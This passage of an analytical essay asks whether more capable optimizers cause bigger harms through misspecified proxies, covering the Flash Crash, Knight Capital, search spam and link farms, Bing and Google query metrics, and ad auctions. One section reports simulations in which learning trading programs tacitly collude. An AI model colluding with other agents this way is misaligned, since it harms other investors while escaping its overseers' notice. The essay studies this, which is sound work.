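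The simulated strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. Funds that traded with borrowed money did far worse. Ordinary US rules require $100 million of capital to hold $100 million of stocks and an equal bet against others. A fund that backs the same positions with $25 million gains or loses four times as much relative to its capital, so it would have lost about a quarter of its capital in those three days. If it then cut its positions to reduce risk, it would have missed part of Friday's recovery. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), a follow-up study, cites press reports that one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

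Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund or trading desk had to sell in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses in credit markets. Its sales pushed down the value of other funds that held nearly the same stocks, and those funds sold too. The follow-up study, which used records of individual trades, dates the main sell-off to the morning of August 6 and finds that firms acting as market makers pulled back from August 8. Khandani and Lo stress that their evidence is indirect, because the funds involved disclosed very little.

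Better technology contributed indirectly. Competition and faster trading had helped cut the simulated strategy's average daily return from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, so funds borrowed more to keep up the returns investors expected. Khandani and Lo also ran the strategy on data from August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse, and found no sign of stress. The system had become more fragile by 2007, but growth in the number and size of similar funds could explain this just as well as better algorithms.

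As in 1987, the programs did what their designers intended. The funds' risk estimates left out the chance that others with the same holdings would sell at the same time. This omission counts as misspecification when judged by the goals of the funds' own investors, who also bore most of the loss.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The Flash Crash, which lasted about half an hour, is the clearest case of a trading program that followed a bad proxy. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the two regulators' investigation.

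Stocks had been falling all day on news of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a heavily traded future on the S&P 500, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, so less selling than usual would move the price.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in stocks it owned. It used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

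- **From 2:32 p.m.:** Many of the first contracts probably went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little. They built up a position of about 3,300 contracts.
- **2:41 to 2:44:** The high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce that position. Trading volume rose, so the program sold faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27:** High-frequency traders bought and resold contracts to each other, trading more than 27,000 while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%. Standing offers to buy were down to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.
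- **2:45:28:** The exchange's safeguards paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. The program continued selling until about 2:51.

By then the trouble had spread to individual stocks. Many firms' trading systems had shut themselves off because prices were moving so sharply, and after staff reviewed the situation, a significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely. Some sell orders found no real buyers and matched with placeholder quotes, which market makers post far from the market price to meet a formal duty to quote. Shares changed hands for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from earlier prices. The exchanges canceled those trades, but if an investor's automatic order had sold a stock at half its earlier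 price, that sale stood.

The program used volume as a proxy for liquidity, the ability to sell without moving the price much. This is reasonable on an ordinary day, since a busy market usually has plenty of willing buyers. But volume also includes purchases by firms that plan to resell within seconds. If two firms trade the same 1,000 contracts between them ten times, volume rises by 10,000 and a program set to sell 9% of volume sells 900 more, although nobody has bought any to keep. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the failure was extremal, because the proxy stopped tracking liquidity in unusual conditions. It was also partly causal, since the program's own selling helped create the volume that made it sell faster.

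The program was not a powerful optimizer, and Daly's *The Telltale Trade* called it unsophisticated. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same company combined manual trading with several algorithms that considered price, time and volume, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. The program used on May 6 sold that many in 20 minutes. Market conditions differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a more capable program would have done less harm. Selling at low prices in a falling market didn't help the company either, so in this case an objective that better matched the company's interests would also have been better for the public.

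The program was not solely to blame. It sold about 35,000 contracts while prices were falling, and investors of the same broad type sold a net total of more than 80,000. Critics have also disputed how aggressively it traded. The data firm Nanex argued that it never placed orders for immediate sale, but a later academic study found that half of its sell orders were of that kind.

Deliberate manipulation may also have contributed to the Flash Crash, along with the misspecified program and a market already short of buyers. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, to trick others into thinking that many people wanted to sell. *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the financial system* (Lo, 2016) quotes the prosecutors' claim that his orders made up 20 to 29% of all standing offers to sell E-Minis for part of the day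 of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this kind of deception.

### What the fastest traders did

High-frequency traders were the most capable programs in the market that day, so their behavior matters more for the link between capability and harm than the sell program's does. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied it in *The Flash Crash*, using confidential records of every E-Mini trade on May 6 and the three days before. From more than 15,000 accounts that traded, they picked out those that bought and sold all day while holding little, and classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. Those 16 made about a third of all trades by volume on the three earlier days.

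The faster traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Neither group would take on anything close to the 75,000 contracts for sale. Each firm's limit was prudent for that firm, but together the limits meant a large seller could use up the usual middlemen's capacity to buy within minutes.

The researchers also compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. Market makers tended to buy as the price fell, which steadies a market, while high-frequency traders tended to buy as it rose and sell as it fell. On the earlier days, prices kept rising for several seconds after high-frequency traders bought, which fits the theory that they profit by trading with slower firms before those firms can update their quotes. During the crash, the relationship between holdings and price changed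 for market makers but not for high-frequency traders.

The fast traders may still have done harm. Behavior that makes little difference in a calm market can make a falling one worse, and the price fell further as they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues do not try to establish cause and effect, but their data rule out the popular idea that the fast programs suddenly began trading erratically.

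Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied many more events, using the largest ten-second price moves in stocks traded on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009. On average, high-frequency traders dampened these moves by buying during sharp falls and selling during sharp rises, and the researchers found little evidence that they caused the moves. But when several stocks made extreme moves at once, high-frequency traders added to the pressure on prices. Fast traders may therefore dampen small, frequent disturbances but worsen rare, widespread ones. Kirilenko and colleagues point out that Nasdaq accounted for only about a third of trading in its own listed stocks in 2010. Data from that exchange alone could miss what the same firms were doing elsewhere.

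### Knight Capital, August 2012

The software fault in Knight's order router began with an old function that the firm had left there, unused since 2003. In July 2012, Knight installed new code in the router incorrectly, and some orders then triggered the old function, which could not recognize when an order had been filled, according to Advisor.ca. The function therefore kept sending more orders. On August 1, Knight traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, while the prices of 148 stocks swung sharply.

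The firm's share price fell 70%, and a competitor bought the company that December. The SEC later imposed a $12 million penalty, its first under the 2010 rule on brokers' controls.

Lo finds it surprising that this happened to Knight, which had some of the best trading technology in the industry. But the quality of Knight's algorithms was irrelevant, because the orders did not result from optimizing anything. Speed did make the fault much more expensive, since nobody could have sent four million orders by telephone in 45 minutes. The incident therefore supports Kirilenko and Lo's claim about computers in general, but it is not evidence that better optimizers cause worse failures.

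### Treasuries, sterling and a mistyped order

Some later events are harder to classify. Shortly after 9:33 a.m. on October 15, 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.15 percentage points and then rebounded, within about ten minutes. This was extraordinary for one of the largest and most stable markets in the world. Lo reports that six months later the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had not settled on a cause. Automated firms might have made the move worse by switching off their programs, or they might have limited it, and new regulations might have made banks less willing to absorb sudden sales.

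Two years later, on October 7, 2016, the pound similarly fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes, then regained much of the loss. It was early in the Asian trading day, when few people trade the pound. The Bank for International Settlements found a combination of causes, with no single program or firm responsible. The test for separating faults from misspecification can't be applied to either case, because it requires knowing which program did the damage and what its designers intended.

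The cause of the sudden fall in European shares on May 2, 2022 is much clearer. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell in portions over the day, which had sold $1.4 billion when the trader canceled the order. Sweden's main share index briefly fell about 8%. Regulators fined Citigroup nearly £62 million two years later.

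The failure in Citigroup's order came from a trader entering the wrong amount and from controls that let so much of the order through. The algorithm had no bug, and its objective was not misspecified, because it would have served its purpose well if the trader had entered the right amount. It limited the damage by selling gradually, whereas a program built to sell everything at once would have done far more damage before anyone noticed.

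### Pausing the market

Exchanges have responded to these events mainly by slowing trading down when prices move too fast. The simplest tool is a circuit breaker, which halts trading after a large price change. US markets adopted breakers covering all stocks after the 1987 crash, but the Flash Crash did not trigger them. A narrower safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did help. It pauses trading in the E-Mini for five seconds when a chain of automatic sell orders would carry the price more than 6 index points outside the current range. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

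Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, which is why such a short pause could stop a crash. During the pause, selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, although we can't tell from a single episode what would have happened without it.

Within weeks, regulators began a trial that paused trading in an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price changed by 10% within five minutes. These pauses came only after the bad trade had happened. Limit-up limit-down bands, which US markets began phasing in during 2013, prevent the trade itself, and would have stopped anyone from buying a $40 share for a penny. If a large company's stock has averaged $50 over the past five minutes and the band is 5%, nobody can trade it below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

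Pauses can also do harm. According to Carlson, some investors sold immediately in 1987 when they heard that the SEC's chairman was open to a brief trading halt, because they feared they couldn't sell later. During the Flash Crash, each firm's automatic pause was sensible on its own, but so many firms paused together that buyers disappeared. A pause seems to work best when it stops all traders at the same time.

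On August 24, 2015, after stocks had fallen sharply overseas, the E-Mini dropped to its 5% limit before the US market opened, so the exchange paused it from 9:25 to 9:30. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 then opened 5.2% below its previous close, according to the SEC analysis reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Over the day, the new bands led to 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of the stocks they held, partly because traders could not work out what a fund was worth while many of its stocks were not trading.

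The bands worked as designed, but they applied to each security separately and didn't account for the links between securities. Portfolio insurers had made a similar mistake by treating each investor separately. Regulators later adjusted the rules for reopening a stock after a halt. Market-wide circuit breakers, which since 2013 have first triggered at a 7% fall in the S&P 500, halted trading on four days in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed each time without a repeat of the absurd prices of 2010.

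### Faster, but not clearly bigger

Kirilenko and Lo were right about speed. The crash of 1987 took a full trading day, and later market-wide shocks took minutes.

| Event | Largest move | Time it took | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1987 | S&P 500 down about 20% | One day | Not until 1989 |
| May 2010 | US indices down a further 5–6% | Minutes | Partial, within half an hour |
| October 2014 | Ten-year US yield down 0.15 points | Minutes | Within about ten minutes |
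| October 2016 | Pound down about 9% | Minutes | Much of it within minutes |
| May 2022 | Swedish index down about 8% | Minutes | Most of it the same day |

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues found the same trend on a much smaller scale. They counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in individual US stocks from 2006 to early 2011 that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. In each one, the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%. Such events were far more common at durations too short for a person to react, and they concluded that markets behave differently once only machines can take part. Other researchers blamed many of these events on a type of order that sweeps through one exchange's quotes without waiting for better prices elsewhere. If they are right, market rules and fragmentation were more to blame than clever algorithms. Most of the moves were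 also tiny, so the count is better evidence of how often these events happened than of how much harm they did.

The evidence that failures became bigger is much weaker. US stocks fell far less in each of the later shocks in the table than in 1987, and all of those shocks reversed much sooner. Single firms can suffer enormous losses, as Knight did, but Knight's loss came from a bug rather than a misspecified objective. The table covers only a few events, and moves in bond yields and currencies are hard to compare with moves in stocks. Even so, if better optimizers strongly tended to cause larger crashes, there should have been at least one algorithmic crash worse than 1987 by now.

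Lo goes further than the original paper and writes that breakdowns "seem to be occurring at an accelerating rate", but several of the incidents he lists were faults. In March 2012, the exchange operator BATS listed its own shares, and a bug sent the price from $15.25 to less than a tenth of a penny in a second and a half. Two months later, Nasdaq's software went into a loop during Facebook's first day of trading. The other faults were Knight's and a 2015 outage of the Bloomberg terminals that many traders rely on. The remaining incidents are the unexplained move in Treasuries, the 2007 losses and the Flash Crash. Lo cites the last two as proof that markets can fail while every system is working normally.

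A rising number of incidents would not settle the question either, because trading was also growing quickly. Kirilenko and Lo report that trading volume in the Dow Jones index's stocks had recently been doubling every 2.9 years. At that rate, volume grows roughly elevenfold in a decade, so a tenfold increase in incidents would still mean slightly fewer incidents per share traded.

Market operators also kept adding safeguards. After the Flash Crash they introduced trading pauses and price bands, and brokers had to install stricter controls. These safeguards could have kept harm level even if faster programs were creating more danger, and nobody can observe how those programs would have behaved under the rules of 1987. The safeguards mostly followed sudden, public and expensive failures, so slower or less visible harms may have received less attention.

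### Trading programs that learn

Most of the programs in these events followed rules that people wrote. Newer programs can learn from experience, and some researchers worry that they could learn to collude. Traders who compete hard for the same opportunity move the price against each other until little profit is left, so they all earn more if they all hold back. An agreement to hold back would normally be illegal, but programs might reach the same result by trial and error without communicating. The programs would be working as designed and earning the firms the profit they wanted, but the less accurate prices would be an external harm to other investors. Exchanges could not easily detect this harm because it would not cause a crash.

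Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed in simulations that trading programs can learn to collude. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. According to the summary in *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025), traders with private information about an asset learned to collude in two ways. One was a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back as long as the price suggests that the others are doing so too, and trade aggressively when it doesn't. The other was a learning bias that made all of them too cautious.

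Greater capability should affect these two routes differently. A price-trigger strategy requires a program to detect when another trader has stopped cooperating and respond in a way that discourages it, so a better learner might collude more. The bias is a mistake that a better learner should be less prone to. It is unknown which effect would be stronger in a real market, and the answer may depend on how clearly prices reveal what other traders are doing.

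Gufler and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, a more advanced method in which a neural network replaces the table and can handle a continuous range of prices and positions. They simulated trading in ten US stocks, with other investors' demand estimated from real data, and compared the learners with ideal traders who understand the market perfectly. The learners found the right general approach, buying more when public information pointed to higher returns and trading less when their own trades would move the price. Their trading also made prices more accurate and the market more liquid.

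Results fell further short of the ideal when many learning programs traded together. Each program learns partly by trying random trades, which move prices and make the other programs' results noisier and harder to learn from. As a result, the programs trade too aggressively as competition increases, earn less than they could, and leave prices less accurate than ideal traders would. A program might therefore do very well in a test on historical prices, where no other program is learning at the same time, but do worse than expected once its competitors adopt it.

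This does not show whether better learners collude less, because Gufler and colleagues made collusion impossible. To study the noise separately, they gave the programs no information that depended on past trades. An experiment that answered the question would keep the market fixed, let the programs react to each other's past behavior, and vary only how well they learn. Even that would be a simulation, without regulators and without human competitors who could profit by undercutting the programs.

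## Did better search ranking make results easier or harder to corrupt?

Most of the trading failures were unintended, but search engines have to cope with people who manipulate rankings for a living, because fooling the ranking is often cheaper than improving a page. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as adversarial failure. Search companies can also spoil their results by setting their engineers a bad target, such as getting people to search more often. Better ranking should help against outsiders, but it can't correct a bad target the company chose.

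### Links as votes

Early search engines relied heavily on matching the words in a query to the words on a page, and a page's owner can write whatever words they like. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) described how badly this worked. One popular engine's top result for "Bill Clinton" was a joke of the day, and only one of the four leading engines listed its own search page in the top ten for a search on its own name. Site owners filled pages with text that readers never saw, and many companies already specialized in manipulating rankings for profit.

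Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the Stanford students who founded Google, proposed to judge a page partly by the links pointing to it. Their score, PageRank, treats each link as a vote. Votes from high-scoring pages count for more, and a page divides its vote equally among all the pages it links to. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T, then with the usual settings:

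PR(A) = 0.15 + 0.85 × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Solving the three equations together gives C the highest score, because two pages link to it. A scores almost as high with only one incoming link, because C links to no other page and its whole vote goes to A.

Now suppose B's owner removes the link to C and creates ten new pages. Each links only to B, and B links to all ten.

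| Page | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.16 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.64 | 5.80 |
| C | 1.19 | 0.33 |

B now easily ranks first, although nobody else thinks any better of it. This arrangement, called a link farm, works because every page gets a base score of 0.15. The ten new pages each pass a little score to B, and the links back and forth keep it circulating among pages that B's owner controls.

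Links had been good evidence because people made them for their readers and gained little from them. Once links raised a site's ranking, owners began to create, trade and buy them, and a link might mean only that somebody wanted traffic. Brin and Page had foreseen some of this danger and suggested giving the 0.15 only to a chosen page or group of pages, which they thought could make it "nearly impossible" to mislead the system. That proved too optimistic. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) describes link schemes as probably still the most common forbidden tactic.

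PageRank made cheating harder. Anyone can repeat a word a hundred times, though Brin and Page made each extra repetition count for less. Faking links typically means running websites or breaking into other people's, as *GEOHunter* (2026) notes in its short history of search spam.

### Content farms, Panda and Penguin

By 2010, publishers known as content farms were ranking well without fake links. They looked up what people were searching for and produced cheap articles to match. Demand Media published thousands a day, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Google demotes ‘low-quality’ websites in search overhaul* (2011). The articles were about what people had searched for, so measuring relevance gave no obvious grounds for rejecting them. As with click-bait, it seems fairer to blame the ranking score than the publishers.

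On February 24, 2011, Google announced a change, later known as Panda, that demoted sites that copied others or added little of value. It noticeably affected 11.8% of US queries, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). Google had just released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Panda did not use the extension's data, so Google used that data as an independent check and found that Panda addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. The check couldn't measure how many good sites Panda had wrongly demoted.

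Two months later, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and, in high-confidence cases, began using data on which sites users had blocked to rank results. The extra signals affected about 2% of US queries. Because blocks now influenced the ranking, they no longer provided an independent check on it, and businesses had a reason to block their rivals. When Panda reached other languages that August, it typically affected 6–9% of queries (Google, *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages*, 2011).

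In April 2012, Google (2012) announced the update now known as Penguin, which targeted link schemes and keyword stuffing, the repetition of search terms to raise a page's rank. One example Google gave was a page of scrambled text whose links were unrelated to the words around them. Penguin noticeably affected 3.1% of queries in English, about 3% in German, Chinese and Arabic, and 5% in Polish, where spam was heavier. PageRank had evidently not ended keyword stuffing after 14 years.

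These percentages are the share of queries whose results changed enough for an ordinary user to notice. They don't measure how bad the spam was or how long the improvement lasted, so Penguin's smaller figure doesn't mean that link spam was a smaller problem than content farms.

Google would not say which signals Penguin used, because spammers would have exploited them. But it encouraged owners to optimize their sites in ways that help readers, such as making pages faster and using words that people search for, so optimization alone is not evidence of corruption. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) notes that publishing guidance about Google's ranking is good for transparency, but that in the past optimization has encouraged sites to focus on rank at the expense of quality.

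### Learning from clicks

Google also ranked pages by how searchers reacted to them, and site owners can't produce those reactions alone. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in the antitrust case *United States v. Google* describes a signal called Navboost, which records the results that people clicked after each query. Google trains it on 13 months of data, an amount Bing would need more than 17 years to collect.

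Like Facebook, Google records whether a person came back after a click, and how quickly. Faking these signals requires imitating many separate searchers convincingly. *GEOHunter* lists networks of hijacked computers among the known tools of search spam, and Google records users' internet addresses partly to detect such networks and fraudulent clicks.

Click data can't help rank results for a query that nobody has tried before. Starting in 2015, Google added RankBrain and other systems that generalize from queries with plenty of data to those with little. Later it added signals based on language models. The court found that these had not replaced Navboost, so Google was combining old and new methods in the early 2020s, and a study of its results from those years can't isolate the effect of any one method.

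### A year of product reviews

The best outside evidence on whether spammers were outpacing search engines covers product reviews. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They compared Google (through Startpage, a privacy service that shows Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo, whose results were extremely similar to Bing's. Their baseline was ChatNoir, a research engine that searches a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages and ranks them by a simple formula based on their text.

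Many review pages carry affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks or buys. Good reviewers use these links, but sites can also earn commissions by recommending products nobody has tested. Bevendorff and colleagues therefore counted affiliate links and manually classified the most common sites in the results.

| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
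| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Spam, as a share of the most common sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |
| Review farms, as a share of the most common sites | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |

Only 2.35% of pages in the whole collection had affiliate links. Some of the difference is harmless, since the searches were for reviews, which often carry such links. But within the commercial engines' results, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive text.

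ChatNoir, the weakest ranker, had the least spam, more likely because nobody bothers to manipulate it than because capability makes corruption worse. Its page collection also differs from the live web, and only 39% of its results were reviews, against 54% for Google, so it was worse at finding what people had asked for. Google had less spam than Bing, even though its far larger audience makes it a more valuable target. The comparison suggests that a large audience attracts spam and that a better ranker can keep much of it out, but three engines (two of them nearly identical) and a baseline are too few to separate these effects properly.

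Google changed its ranking eleven times during the study. Three "helpful content" updates targeted pages written mainly to rank well, and three other updates targeted product reviews. Bevendorff and colleagues measured the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages in the results. On Google, this number dropped sharply after September 2022, then dropped by less after updates in February and April 2023. Affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates. On Bing, the number fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, either because Bing cracked down or because Google's updates had put some spam sites out of business.

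Both engines returned fewer pages stuffed with affiliate links at the end than at the start. But the pages' vocabulary kept getting more repetitive in all the engines, so Bevendorff and colleagues doubt that overall quality improved. They think the data fit a constant struggle, with spam repeatedly entering and leaving the results, better than steady decline or progress.

One year of data can't show whether Google got worse over a decade, which was the complaint that prompted the study. The evidence for the sharpest drop is also thin, because the researchers collected results once in August 2022, just before the first two updates, and not again until late October. They also didn't measure harm to shoppers, who might have bought good headphones on the advice of a bad page.

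Later work fills only some of the gaps. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) ran the same queries in October 2023 and March 2024 and found that only 35.7% of the pages listed for a typical query in October were still there in March. Google completed three general updates and two spam updates during the study, but they did not have a large effect on the average quality of the sites. An update can evidently reshuffle many results without improving them much, though averages may hide gains on the worst queries.

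Google was still issuing spam updates in August and September 2026, according to *User First Intelligence* (2026). The same paper cites trade press reports that since September Google has served altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings. One tracking company estimated that this affected 5% to 20% of the results pages that rank-tracking services collect. If the reports are right, outside researchers who collect results automatically will find it harder to tell whether spam is increasing.

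### How spammers adapted

Each improvement in ranking seems to have reduced the old abuse and encouraged a more expensive kind. Stuffing a page with keywords costs almost nothing, while link farms require websites and content farms require a steady supply of articles. By 2023, one of the best ways to rank for product reviews was to be a well-known magazine. Magazines were the most common type of site among the new entrants to the 30 sites that appeared most often in Google's results. Bevendorff and colleagues take this as a hint that adding a low-quality review section to a respected site is profitable.

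Expensive abuse is also harder to recognize. The two main researchers sorted the sites independently and disagreed seven times about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, and five times about whether it was a review farm or spam. If two specialists can't agree, an automated filter will let some junk through or demote some honest publishers.

Spammers can avoid much of the cost by using somebody else's reputation. Other people had probably owned some of the spam sites in the study before selling them or losing them to hackers. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) counted search results in which spammers had used other people's websites to advertise illegal goods and services. On Google, the number fell from 6.9 million in November 2022 to 5.1 million a year later, but the number of different contact details in the advertisements rose by more than half. On Bing,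 the number of results fell from about 459,000 to 672. Ranking established sites higher gives spammers more reason to hijack them, which also harms the sites' owners.

It is harder to say whether searchers are worse off overall, because nobody has measured spam consistently since 1998. But a search engine that can't find its own home page is clearly worse than one that lists too many affiliate sites.

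### When worse results raise the score

Search companies can also set themselves the wrong targets, a problem separate from spam. The clearest example is an A/B test at Microsoft's Bing in which a bug gave people very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives were trying to increase its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by their own measures.

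People who don't find an answer search again, and ads look better when the ordinary results are useless. A software fault caused the bad results, but it exposed a misspecified objective, because an optimizer built to raise queries per user would have been rewarded for making the results worse.

Kohavi and colleagues split the total number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

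A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment's design fixes the number of users, so only the other two factors can change. The next table uses invented figures for one user over a month and assumes the bug raises queries by 10%, as it did at Bing.

| Version of the engine | Sessions | Queries per session | Total queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
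| With the bug, at first | 10 | 2.2 | 22 |
| With the bug, once users lose patience | 8 | 2.2 | 17.6 |
| With better ranking, at first | 10 | 1.8 | 18 |
| With better ranking, once users come to rely on it | 12 | 1.8 | 21.6 |

In a short test, the bug scores higher than the better ranking on total queries. The better ranking overtakes it only after people change their habits, and the company may have made its decision by then. The bug doesn't raise sessions per user at any stage, and in the long run the better engine has more of them. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judged its experiments. They also recommended reducing queries per session, but only if people complete their tasks, since a user who gives up after one query would otherwise count as a success. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter from Kohavi's later textbook, adds that Bing weighs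 revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience, because pursuing revenue alone could fill the page with ads.

Sessions per user is still a proxy. Someone who gives up and tries again an hour later adds two sessions to the count. The number may also barely change during a short experiment, and it works as a warning only if dissatisfied people can easily switch to another search engine.

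### The dispute over query growth at Google

Google faced a similar choice in 2019. On February 5, an advertising executive emailed colleagues to declare a "Search revenue code yellow", an internal emergency (exhibit published by the US Department of Justice). A draft company goal from the day before was to make commercial searches grow faster than they otherwise would and to significantly improve the experience for people who wanted to buy something (US Department of Justice, 2023). In May, after the emergency had ended, the same executive wrote that the ads team wanted to reverse a loss of revenue caused by fewer queries and was "neutral to mechanism" (another exhibit, US Department of Justice, 2023).

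Ben Gomes, who ran Google Search, objected during the emergency. According to Search Engine Land, he wrote that the company could easily get more queries in the short term in "user negative ways", such as turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. He also worried that growth was "all we are thinking about". The bug at Bing had exposed the same perverse incentives.

At the trial, Gomes said he had been describing things that Google "would never do". According to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), he testified that he was frustrated when he sent the email at six in the morning, and that he disliked queries as a metric because a better product should help people find answers quickly. After the emergency, Google created a new metric that counts groups of queries instead of individual ones. The court's opinion quotes an exhibit stating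 that Google considers users' needs when it changes its search engine, because people who don't find what they want will look elsewhere.

The emails show that Google's managers felt pressure to pursue a bad proxy, and that at least one of them understood the danger. They don't show that Google made its results worse to get more queries. If it had done so after Gomes's warning, the harm would have come from a trade-off Google accepted rather than from a misspecified objective.

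Users' protection depends partly on how easily they can leave. In 2024 the court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. It found that many people stay with the default engine, although it also called Google the best in the industry. In a 2020 experiment, Google deliberately worsened parts of its ranking for about three months. Quality fell about twice as much as it would if Google removed all of Wikipedia from its results, yet search revenue fell by only 0.66–0.99%.

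Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, cautioned that much worse results might drive away far more traffic. But revenue would have been only a weak sign of a moderate decline in quality, whether the cause was spam or Google's own decision.

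## Did more precise ad delivery do more harm?

When someone opens a page or feed that has room for an ad, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Better prediction helps the platform pick the ad the person is most likely to click. That can spare people ads they don't care about, but it can also direct fraudulent ads to the people most likely to fall for them.

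### How an ad wins the auction

Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 per click and a seller of fake miracle pills bids $0.50. The platform earns money only when somebody clicks, so it multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click. If it predicts that 2% of people will click on the shoes and 3% on the pills, it expects to earn an average of 4 cents each time it shows the shoes and 1.5 cents each time it shows the pills, so the shoe shop wins every auction.

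Now suppose the platform learns to tell people apart. One person in ten is worried about their health and has a 12% chance of clicking on the pill ad. Everyone else has a 2% chance, so the average is still 3%. For the worried people, the ad is now worth 6 cents, so the pill seller wins.

Better prediction doesn't always help the fraudster. If the pill seller bids $1.50, a platform using only average response rates would value the ad at 4.5 cents and show it to everyone. A more precise platform would value it at 18 cents for worried people and 3 cents for the rest, so only worried people would see it.

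| Pill seller's bid | Prediction | People per 1,000 who see the pills | Clicks on the pills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.50 | Average only | 0 | 0 |
| $0.50 | Per person | 100 | 12 |
| $1.50 | Average only | 1,000 | 30 |
| $1.50 | Per person | 100 | 12 |

More precise delivery can therefore raise or lower the number of victims, depending on whether the bad ad would have won without it. In both cases, the platform shows the pills to the people who are easiest to fool.

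Many platforms also score the quality of an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

If quality adds 3 cents to the shoe ad's score and nothing to the pill ad's, the shoe ad beats a $0.50 bid from the pill seller by 7 cents to 6, even among worried people. It still loses to a bid of $1.50. A quality score protects users only if it has enough weight to offset the high bids a determined fraudster is willing to make.

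The "action" in the formula is whatever the advertiser wants, such as a click or a purchase. Advertisers generally give Meta a budget, and Meta bids for each user on their behalf without reporting the individual bids, so Meta's machine learning controls every term in the formula. An honest shop does better optimizing for purchases than for clicks, because it stops paying for people who click out of curiosity. When the shop is fraudulent, the same optimization finds the people most likely to be defrauded.

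### When showing more ads earned Google less

Advertising also produced one of the clearest examples of an operator fixing a proxy that was hurting the operator itself. If Google adds more ads to its search results, revenue rises the same day, so the change looks like a success in a short A/B test. But Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) warn in *Focus on the Long-Term* that such a test may not predict the results once users change their behavior. People who keep seeing poor ads may stop looking at ads. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), the three Google researchers call this ads blindness and the opposite change sightedness.

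To measure ad blindness, the researchers showed one group of users a changed set of ads for weeks while a second group saw the usual ones. Then they showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what people had learned during those weeks.

That method measures learning only at the end, so they also used one that tracks it as it happens. It compares people who see the changed ads every day with people Google randomly picks to see them for a single day. Both groups see the same kind of ads that day, but only the first has had time to get used to them.

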